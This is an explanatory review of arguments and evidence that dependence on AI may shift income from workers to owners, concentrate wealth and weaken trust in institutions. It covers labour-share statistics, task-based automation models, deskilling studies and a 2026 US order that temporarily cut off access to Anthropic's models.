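# Dependence on AI, concentrated wealth and trust in institutions: the proposed mechanisms and the evidence so far

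## The claim in five steps, and the terms it uses

Some economists, lawyers and political scientists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make societies both more unequal and less trusting. As people, firms and governments come to depend on AI, they argue, wealth will gather in fewer hands, and confidence in governments, courts, the press and universities will fall. Hardly anyone defends the whole argument at once. Put together from its separate parts, it has five steps:

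1. People, firms and governments come to depend on AI: they rely on it in ways that would be costly or slow to reverse.
2. Firms give AI tasks that they used to pay people to do, so less of the economy's income goes to workers and more goes to owners.
3. Few people own much capital, and few companies supply the leading AI systems, so the owners' extra income makes wealth more concentrated.
4. Trust in institutions falls by three routes. Economic insecurity turns people against those who govern them, false information makes them doubt what they see and read, and institutions lose respect through their own use of AI.
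5. Inequality and distrust feed each other, because rich people gain influence over policy while everyone else loses the means, or the will, to make governments share income out.

Not all of the steps depend on one another. Doubt about information could spread even if AI destroyed no jobs, because a forged video of a judge can damage trust in the courts of a country where everyone's wages are rising. Economic insecurity does require lost income, or at least the fear of it. Wealth could also concentrate without any loss of trust, if most people were content with what they had. Each link therefore needs its own evidence, and evidence against one leaves several others unaffected.

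### Who argues for which steps

Stephanie Bell, a researcher at the non-profit Partnership on AI, and the economist Anton Korinek come closest to making the full claim. In *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), they argue that AI's effects on jobs may aggravate inequality, that inequality undermines democracy, and that a weaker democracy then adopts policies that raise inequality further. In their summary for the Brookings Institution, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), they separate this danger from misinformation and deepfakes (realistic forged images, sound or video), so their version leaves out one of the routes to distrust.

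The legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another, and they call these systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their argument could hold even if incomes were equal. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, is most concerned with who owns AI, and thinks the usual focus on misinformation may oversimplify the problem. If a few companies come to dominate AI, he expects them to take a disproportionate share of the profits and gain control over information. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, worry about both concentrated wealth and weakened sources of trustworthy information, but list them as separate risks.

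Dependence gets less attention, and it is not always the first step. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people at Google, warned early of "material reliance and unhealthy dependence" on these assistants. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), dependence comes last, after firms displace workers and productive power gathers in a few platform companies that society then has to rely on.

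Officials and prominent scientists tend to address only the economic part of the claim. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers". According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, said in November that competition among AI companies could make the technology "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", but that if only a handful of companies won, the gains would go to their owners. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement that Korinek helped to organise. The passage quoted by the news agency AP warns of "large-scale job displacement" but also raises the prospect of "major gains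 in living standards". Ajay Agrawal, another organiser, said that whether AI concentrates wealth "is not predetermined".

Researchers treat the steps piecemeal partly because they classify them under different headings. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue summarised in Shen (2026), *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, puts overreliance under human–computer interaction, false beliefs under misinformation, and job loss and inequality under socioeconomic and environmental harm. Much of the writing also presents arguments without new data. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 768 studies on well-being and classed 54% of them as conceptual. For social cohesion, a heading that covers misinformation, concentrated power and weakening trust, the figure was 64%. Their searches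 stopped at the end of 2024, so newer measurements may have changed these shares somewhat.

### Income, wealth and market concentration

Income is what a household receives over a period, such as wages, profits, interest, rent and state benefits. Wealth is what it owns on a given date, minus its debts. Wealth concentration is the share of all household wealth held by a small group at the top, often the richest 1%.

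The labour share connects income to the argument about AI. It is the part of an economy's or a firm's income that goes to workers, and the remainder is the capital share:

labour share = pay and benefits of workers ÷ total income

The labour share can fall while workers grow richer. If it starts at 60%, and total income then rises by 10% while total pay rises by 4%, it drops to about 57%.

Published figures for the labour share depend heavily on what is counted in the numerator and denominator. For its *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) divides the compensation of workers in that sector by the sector's output at current prices. That ratio fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Fortune (2026). The US Commerce Department divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the income from all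 production in the country. Its figure for the third quarter was 49.6%, as reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The data company Haver Analytics puts the share at 61% for 2022. Comparing Haver's figure with the Commerce Department's would wrongly suggest that the share had collapsed, so only changes within one series are safe to compare.

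Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for a market's sales. Economists often measure it by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares. Four firms with 25% each give 2,500, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200. A concentrated market need not mean concentrated wealth. If pension funds that cover the whole population owned a monopoly, its profits would reach everyone. Wealth could also be concentrated without any concentrated market, for example if one family owned large stakes in fifty competing firms.

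The most confusing case is a country where wage gaps narrow while wealth becomes more concentrated. Imagine one with 100 households. Fifty live on low wages, 49 live on high wages, and one owns all the firms and lives on their profits. The firms then adopt AI, which helps the low-paid workers produce more and does some of the high-paid workers' work. Suppose that investors value the firms at ten times a year's profit, and that each of the 99 wage-earning households has $100,000 in savings throughout.

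| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low wage | $30,000 | $36,000 |
| High wage | $90,000 | $80,000 |
| High wage as a multiple of low wage | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Owner's yearly profit | $3.0 million | $4.68 million |
| Labour share | 66% | 55% |
| Owner's share of all wealth | 75% | 83% |

A study of wages in this country would correctly find that AI reduced inequality, while a study of wealth would correctly find that AI increased it. Barr (2026), in the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, suggested something like the wage result, saying that lower- and middle-income workers might gain most from AI. The speech's full title also asks about income and wealth inequality. The text on the Bank for International Settlements website has footnotes to the Gini index, which summarises how unevenly income is spread, and to the Federal Reserve's separate accounts of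 how wealth is distributed among households.

### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Institutional trust is people's stated confidence in bodies such as governments, courts, the press and universities. Researchers usually measure it with a survey question, such as a rating of parliament from 0 to 10. Trustworthiness is how far the institution deserves that confidence, whatever people think of it. A European Commission expert group applied a version of this idea to AI systems. Its seven requirements for trustworthy AI include robustness, transparency and accountability, and none of them measures public opinion. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) adopts these requirements.

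Trust and trustworthiness can change independently. If a tax office hands its assessments to an AI system that makes more mistakes than the staff did, and nobody finds out, the office becomes less trustworthy but trust in it stays the same. If a forged recording of a judge taking a bribe circulates around the country, trust in the court drops even though the court is as honest as before. A fall in trust is therefore not always bad. If the tax office's errors come to light and people trust it less, they have corrected their own mistake. Hartzog and Silbey's case is mainly about trustworthiness, so a survey of public confidence could neither confirm nor refute it.

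Three attitudes to politics also need separate names. Trust in a government is confidence in the people and bodies currently in charge. Satisfaction with democracy is a judgement of how well the political system works in one's country. Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make binding decisions, including ones a person dislikes. (Philosophers also use the word for whether the authority actually has that right, a moral question that surveys can't settle.) A voter whose party has just lost an election may distrust the new cabinet but still think democracy works well and pay taxes without complaint, while another voter may like the cabinet but think the political system is fundamentally flawed. A finding of lower trust in the current government therefore doesn't show that people reject elections or courts.

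### The research methods in plain words

Studies of AI and jobs often begin with an AI exposure score, an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers take a list of the tasks in an occupation, and human raters or a language model judge whether AI could help with each one. If it could help with 12 of a paralegal's 20 tasks, the score is 0.6. The score does not show whether any law firm has bought the software, or whether AI would help paralegals or replace them. Scores also vary depending on who builds them. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) found that current models differ widely in which occupations and sectors they class as vulnerable.

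Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a change without an experiment, by comparing how outcomes move over time in a group the change affects and a group it barely affects. For example, if employment of young workers falls by 10% in highly exposed jobs and by 3% in jobs with little exposure, the estimated effect is the difference, 7 percentage points. This assumes that employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI. If rising interest rates hit software companies harder than hospitals in the same months, some of those 7 points are due to interest rates. The estimate also depends on which exposure score researchers use to sort workers into the two groups.

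A standard deviation measures how spread out a set of values is, and is roughly their typical distance from the average. Researchers use it to compare results from different scales. If trust ratings from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.2 points. For bell-shaped data, that would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, a change few people would notice in daily life.

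A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how much chance in who was sampled might have affected it. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. On average, the experts estimated an 18.0% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 by concentrating power and resources among those who own it, with a 95% interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. That interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion of such experts. It does not mean that the true risk probably lies between 12% and 25%, since the whole profession could be wrong in the same direction.

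The last tool is the preregistered survey experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, such as one about AI replacing workers and one on a neutral topic, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a sizeable difference in their answers comes from the text. Preregistration means that the researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so they cannot try twenty comparisons and report only the one that worked. The method is good at identifying causes, but reading about job losses is different from losing a job, and answers given five minutes after reading may change within days.

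### Why inequality can rise during the AI boom without AI causing it

Mentxaka and colleagues say a causal claim requires a specified intervention, an outcome, a comparison, and assumptions that justify treating the comparison as fair. "Inequality has risen since companies adopted AI" has a vague outcome and no comparison. The comparison it needs is the same economy over the same years without AI, which nobody can observe.

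Barr said that the American labour share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). That was two decades before ChatGPT. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the split between pay and profits largely predate the AI boom. The JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, whose note appears in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), found that the return on capital was higher after the pandemic than before it, so the pandemic could instead explain the most recent part of the fall. Economists also disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, older kinds of automation and changes in how businesses record income, according to International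 Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). For example, an owner-manager who takes profits instead of a salary lowers the measured labour share without becoming any richer.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate for trust. *Could AI help remake liberal democracy* (2026), a blog post on a new book by the economist Daron Acemoglu, describes rising inequality and declining confidence in democratic institutions across many advanced democracies. Either trend could be driving the other, or a third cause could be driving both. Causation may also run from inequality to AI, if very rich investors are more willing than most to fund expensive and uncertain technology.

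Haver Analytics notes a widespread expectation that investment in AI will push the labour share down further, but says "it hasn't happened yet". However, a national total can stay level while AI lowers pay in some occupations and raises it in others, or while a fall in one industry coincides with a hiring boom in another. The national figures are therefore weak evidence of whether AI has had an effect, whether they are flat or falling.

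## When using AI becomes depending on it

People rely on an AI system when they act on what it produces. They depend on it when stopping has also become difficult or slow. An accountant relies on a chatbot without depending on it if it drafts her letters but she could go back to writing them herself by spending an extra half hour a day. If her firm has doubled her client list because the drafting is so quick, she depends on it, even though she can still write a letter as well as ever.

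Some researchers use the word "dependence" more loosely. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which is about software engineers, treats functional, repeated use of a tool as dependence. By that standard, almost every office worker depends on a search engine, and the word can't be used to distinguish people who could stop from people who couldn't.

Trust is an attitude to a system, while reliance is behaviour, a distinction that *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) takes from the researchers Lee and See. An accountant may think a chatbot's tax advice is poor but use it anyway for lack of time. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong. Nearly half of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) look only at whether people follow incorrect advice and ignore correct advice. A newer method also looks at people's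 own answers, and counts how often they keep a right one despite bad advice or correct a wrong one after good advice. Both methods measure mistakes, so neither would detect complete dependence on a flawless system.

Emotional attachment to a chatbot is different from dependence on it, although the terms for them overlap. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, looks for conversations in which reliance has become compulsive or exclusive, or has reduced the user's autonomy. It does not set a threshold for intensity, because that would require deciding how much emotional support is too much. *Early Signals* describes research in which people felt more attached to an AI after five weeks of social and emotional use but did not become more dependent on it.

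### The withdrawal test

Dependence is easy to miss while the AI is available. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the last stage, those who had asked for help gave on average 0.22 fewer correct answers a minute than their middle-stage scores suggested, while those who had not asked gave 0.15 more.

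One way to measure dependence on AI is to take the AI away and see what is lost. Suppose a translator produced 2,000 words a day before she adopted AI and 5,000 with it. When the AI disappears, she manages 1,600 a day and needs two months to get back to 2,000. The drop from 5,000 to 2,000 is the benefit of the tool, which she would lose with any useful tool. She would have avoided the further drop of 400 words and the two months of recovery if she had never started using AI. If customers have also cut the price per word because every translator now uses AI, 2,000 words a day may no longer pay her rent, even after her skill has recovered.

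### Workers: skills that fade or never form

Workers' skills can fade when AI takes over the tasks in which they practiced them. Beginners may never acquire those skills if AI does the simple jobs they used to learn on. People can also get out of the habit of trying, which would look like lost skill in a test that takes the AI away, even if they still had the skill.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments in which some participants had access to AI and then lost it. In the first, 354 Americans worked through twelve fraction problems, about half of them with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. The AI was then removed without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants who had had the AI solved 57% of these, against 74% for the others, and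 skipped 20%, against 11%.

Part of that gap may have come from the design. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants who had copied the AI's answers. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they screened everyone beforehand with a short test. The gap shrank to 71% with AI against 77% without, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Among those with AI, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. These two groups had similar scores in the screening test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

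The effect in these experiments more likely came from missed practice or reduced effort than from lost skill, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Participants had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on right answers. We can't tell from these experiments whether the effect would last until the next day or build up over years of daily use.

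Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, which followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

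The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show what would happen if the doctors lost AI permanently, because they were still using it in their other examinations.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics carried out a total of 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers permanently removed it. The study used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

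| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may wear off once they stop using AI. Their own trial can't settle this, partly because the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The interval around the before-and-after comparison is also wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

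Weak evidence from colonoscopy suggests that training with AI may help beginners learn rather than prevent them from learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who learned conventionally. But they studied only six endoscopists, and software that points out a polyp may teach people something that a chatbot that gives a finished answer does not.

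In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April over privacy concerns, which let researchers see how people worked after losing access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studies more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over four working days before the block and four after it. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they got slightly less routine work done, such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose too.

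Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute this to ChatGPT often being wrong about code, so that beginners lost time on its mistakes. If so, these beginners were over-relying on ChatGPT without depending on it. The block also did not fully cut programmers off from AI, since they could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude or Bard, or disguise their location to reach ChatGPT. ChatGPT was only about four months old at the time, and AI has since become so much better at programming that the result is now mostly of historical interest.

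*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy chatbot users in South Korea, six of them students, who were asked to go without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. They put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long things would take. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The researchers attribute these difficulties more to people having rearranged their work around instant help than to lost skill. Participants also felt they had little choice about using chatbots, because everyone around them did. One graduate student said "you're the only one losing out if you don't". The researchers had chosen people who scored as dependent on chatbots, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

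### Firms: work arranged around one supplier

Companies rearrange their work in the same way, on a larger scale. Suppose an insurer uses an AI model to sort its claims. Its staff write hundreds of instructions for that model and store their records in the supplier's format, and the insurer replaces most of its claims assessors with a few people who check the model's decisions. Changing supplier would mean redoing the instructions and the records. These costs are a form of lock-in, which can also be profitable for the supplier. Giving up AI altogether would mean hiring and training assessors again. If rival insurers have meanwhile used AI to cut their premiums, even an insurer that kept all its assessors may be unable to afford to go back to working without AI.

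The evidence at this level consists mostly of what executives say. *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, June 2026) reports the view of Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, that European companies have no ready alternative to American models. A survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute found that 43% of organisations put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty, meaning control over their own technology, when they decided where to run AI. Both sources have a commercial interest, so their claims are weaker evidence than a measurement of what firms lose when their AI goes down. The survey result is still plausible. Each company saves money by choosing the best model available, so many of them depend on the same few suppliers.

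### States: lost expertise and foreign suppliers

A tax office that replaces its assessors with an AI system loses the people who could do the work by hand. After some years it may also lose the people who could tell whether the system works well, and it then has to rely on the supplier's word. This argument is based on how organisations learn. Measuring the loss would require a test in a real government office where staff work without the system.

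A government that relies on foreign suppliers can also have its access cut off by another government, as happened in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic, an American AI company, had released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone.

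The US government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic considered a minor flaw. Two weeks later, it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Ordinary customers, including those in Europe, got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after nearly three weeks without it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

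Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the US government was not aiming at Europe. It says the order covered foreigners because export control was probably the only legal tool immediately available, and notes that Americans lost the models too. This account of the motive seems right, but the order showed that the US government can cut Europeans off within hours. When the government relaxed the restrictions, it let American organisations back in first.

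It is much less clear how much Europe lost. Birchall writes that the technology is part of the daily operations of hundreds of thousands of businesses, but Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few companies can have built much around it. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because businesses lost a new and better tool but kept the old ones, the episode shows who controls access but very little about how much harm a complete cut-off would do.

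*Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, published in The Decoder, quotes several researchers who disagree about what Europe should do. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen thinks the consequences could be serious because AI is so deeply integrated into the economy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants joint investment in European models and chips, modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't believe Europe can compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts, tie them to investment in data centres and back them with credible trade threats.

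### Why dependence alone does not concentrate wealth

People can depend on a technology without making its suppliers rich enough to change the distribution of wealth. Most factories stop within seconds if the electricity fails, so a withdrawal test would show an almost total loss of output. But many governments regulate what electricity networks may charge, or own the networks themselves, and one power station's electricity is as good as another's. Many companies could not do their accounts without spreadsheets. Microsoft has earned a great deal from Excel, but a customer who finds it too expensive can open most of the same files in a free program, which limits what Microsoft can charge.

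Dependence on AI can enrich suppliers only if customers can't get something nearly as good elsewhere and no regulator or contract holds the price down. In *Keeping Europe’s Technological Choices Open*, Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026) say that AI is easier to withdraw than older technologies. No single gatekeeper can easily take away writing, printing or email, they argue, while access to the most advanced AI often runs through chokepoints such as computing power, platforms and export controls. The events of June support their argument about access but are weaker evidence about price, since customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or on its competitors. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit a supplier's power, although Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder that nobody should count on companies continuing to release them.

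Ballesteros and Lundblad suggest that governments write protections into their contracts, which could require suppliers to guarantee continued access, let customers move their work elsewhere, provide a fallback if a service disappears, and pay real penalties when it does. They admit that a large customer's bargaining power works mainly on companies that want to keep their customers, and less well when a government acts on security grounds.

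Wealth could also become concentrated even if AI suppliers earn almost nothing. If competition makes AI as cheap as Barr, the Federal Reserve governor, thought possible, an employer that can replace half its staff with nearly free software still saves their wages, at least until its rivals do the same and prices fall. What matters in this case is how much employers depend on people. A strike tests that dependence by withdrawing labor, and it costs the employer less if AI can do the strikers' jobs. Some writers extend the argument to governments, which might need their citizens less as taxpayers and soldiers.

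Even then, the result depends on who owns the firms and what governments do about it. In *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* (2026), Sara Riso of Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on work, points to the Industrial Revolution. She writes that real wages lagged behind productivity for several decades, and that the gains spread only as societies built up labour laws, public education and social insurance. Factories depended on their machines just as heavily after those reforms as before, so dependence alone can't explain why workers began to share in the gains.

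## How automation can move income from workers to owners

An insurer that replaces its claims assessors with AI no longer pays their wages. The savings may go to customers as lower prices, to the remaining staff as higher pay, or to the owners as profit. How much each group gets depends on how much cheaper the AI is than the assessors, what other work the assessors can find, and how hard rival insurers compete.

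### The task model

Much of the later research on AI builds on the model of production in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The model treats output as the result of many tasks. Insuring cars, for example, involves selling policies, checking documents, assessing damage and paying claims. People can do some tasks and capital (machines, software or computing power) can do others. Where both can do a task, firms choose whichever is cheaper.

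If an economy has 100 tasks, each always accounting for 1% of total spending, and people do 60 of them while capital does 40, the labour share is 60%. If AI then takes over six of the tasks people do, spending on those six no longer goes to wages, and the labour share falls to 54%. This displacement effect also pushes pay down, because the people who did those six tasks now compete for work in the other 54.

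The productivity effect pushes pay up. AI does the six tasks more cheaply, so the economy can produce more, and firms need more of the work that people still do. If six new tasks for people also appear, such as checking the AI's decisions, people do 60 of 106 tasks, and the labour share recovers to about 57%. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour.

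They used industry statistics to estimate how these effects had changed over the previous three decades. Displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing. New tasks had added less to the demand for labour, and productivity had grown more slowly. They inferred the effects from changes in industries' wages and output and did not observe the tasks themselves.

Automation can cost workers a lot even when it saves firms very little. If an assessor costs $40 a claim and software costs $39, the insurer saves $1 a claim by switching, but workers lose $40 in wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation with such small gains "so-so". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that gradual automation always starts this way, because firms switch as soon as the two costs are equal. The gain grows later if the software's cost falls to $10, say, while the assessor's would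 have stayed near $40. They estimate that in the American industries they studied, machines' productivity at individual tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they call "heroic".

### Higher wages, smaller share

The labour share and the average wage are connected by an identity, which is true by definition whatever has caused either of them to change:

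average wage = labour share × output per worker

Say that 100 workers produce an output of 100, and the labour share is 60%. Automation then reduces the share to 54%. The table shows three possible outcomes, depending on how much output grows.

| | Before | Output up 15% | Output up 11% | Output up 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 115 | 111 | 105 |
| Total wages | 60 | 62.1 | 60 | 56.7 |
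| Change in average wage | | +3.5% | 0% | −5.5% |
| Owners' income | 40 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 48.3 |
| Change in owners' income | | +32% | +28% | +21% |

Total wages stay the same if output grows by about 11% (60 ÷ 54 ≈ 1.11). If output grows more than that, workers earn more than before, although their share has fallen. Owners gain in all three cases and would lose only if output shrank by more than 13%. Some workers also own shares and would receive part of this gain. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) finds that broad ownership is one of the conditions under which automation raises households' consumption.

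The identity gives average pay only for people who still have jobs, so that average can rise while workers as a group lose income. If output grows by 5% and ten of the 100 workers become unemployed, the remaining 90 share 56.7 in wages. Their average pay rises by 5%, but the original 100 workers together earn 5.5% less.

The average also hides differences between occupations. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model three groups of workers. The pay of people whose work AI can do, such as translators and routine programmers, falls in absolute terms because they compete with AI on price. The pay of people needed to build AI grows faster than the economy, while the pay of everyone else, including doctors and teachers, grows at the same rate as the economy. In the model, the pay gap between AI builders and replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI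 is, so it would not close even if many replaceable workers retrained as AI engineers.

In the version of this model where AI suppliers compete, all income ends up as wages, because production uses only people and AI built by people. The income that translators lose therefore goes to other workers, not to owners. When Jackson and Kanik give one company a monopoly on AI, its owners make a profit. The monopolist also charges more and sells less AI, so the translators' pay falls less than under competition, but the economy grows less too.

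### How easily AI can replace people

The effect of cheaper AI on the labour share depends on how readily firms replace workers with it. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which firms increase the AI they use per worker when the price of AI falls by 1% relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1, they use 1% more AI per worker, which offsets the lower price, so spending on AI relative to wages doesn't change. The labour share shrinks if the elasticity is 2, because firms use 2% more AI per worker, and grows if it is 0.5, because they use only 0.5% more.

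Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives a formula for wages in an economy with workers, AI capital, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. When the amount of AI capital grows by 1%, the percentage change in the wage is

(1 − α) × s − (1 − 1/σ) × s

Here α is the share of production costs that goes to ordinary capital, s is AI's share of firms' combined spending on AI and workers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. Yango sets α at 0.33, s at 0.206 and σ at 2, which gives 0.138 − 0.103 = 0.035. So if AI capital grows by 10%, output rises by about 1.4% and wages by 0.35%, while the labour share falls by about 1% of its previous level.

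The labour share falls when σ is above 1, but wages fall only when σ is above 1/α, or about 3. Between 1 and 3, workers earn higher wages but receive a smaller share of income, as they do in the middle of the range between so-so and highly productive automation.

When AI is a near-perfect substitute for workers, σ is extremely large and the second term is almost equal to s. With the same values for α and s, 10% more AI would then lower wages by about 0.7% instead of raising them. The effect is the same as if many new workers arrived in a country that had no more offices, vehicles or machines for them to use. Each worker would add less to output, so employers would pay less. Yango's formula holds the amount of ordinary capital fixed, and wages would fall less if investors built more of it.

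Yango considers elasticities above 3 implausible. The estimates he cites are mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest is about 1.3. But they measure how easily older kinds of capital replace workers, a limitation that *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) also notes. A loom or a delivery van can replace people in a few tasks, while an AI agent may be able to do most of an office job. Joel Prakken, writing for Haver Analytics, considers AI agents near-perfect substitutes for workers in certain occupations. The older estimates are therefore weak evidence that wages are safe.

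They also don't fit Yango's prediction for the labour share. He says the evidence supports an elasticity above 1, but most of the estimates he cites are below 1, and at those values more AI would raise the labour share in his model. The task model avoids this problem because the labour share can fall when machines take over more tasks, even if machines and people are poor substitutes overall.

### Autor and Kausik's argument

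Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, make the stronger claim that a lower labour share would probably raise wages in rich countries. They start from the identity above and add that output per worker depends on the labour share. In a country with a lot of capital, giving more of the work to capital increases output. Workers then get a smaller share of a larger total, and wages peak at some labour share.

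In the simplest version of Autor and Kausik's model, with an elasticity of 1, the wage is λ × k^(1−λ), where λ is the labour share and k is the amount of capital per worker. If k is 10, a labour share of 60% gives a wage of 1.51, 43% gives 1.60 and 20% gives 1.26. Reducing the share from 60% to 43% would therefore help workers, but reducing it to 20% would hurt them. Autor and Kausik prove that the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. In this version, that share falls as capital per worker rises.

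They then estimated the effect in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and found the labour share above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve. In the United States, they estimated that a 1% fall in the share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They attributed about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. They estimated that a slight rise in the share in the other countries between 1995 and 2021 slowed wage growth there by about 6%.

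These results imply very large gains in output. For wages to rise by 2.4% while labor's share falls by 1%, output per worker has to rise by about 3.4%. At the same ratio, the earlier example, where the share fell from 60% to 54%, would require output to grow by roughly 40%, far more than the 15% that was enough to raise wages.

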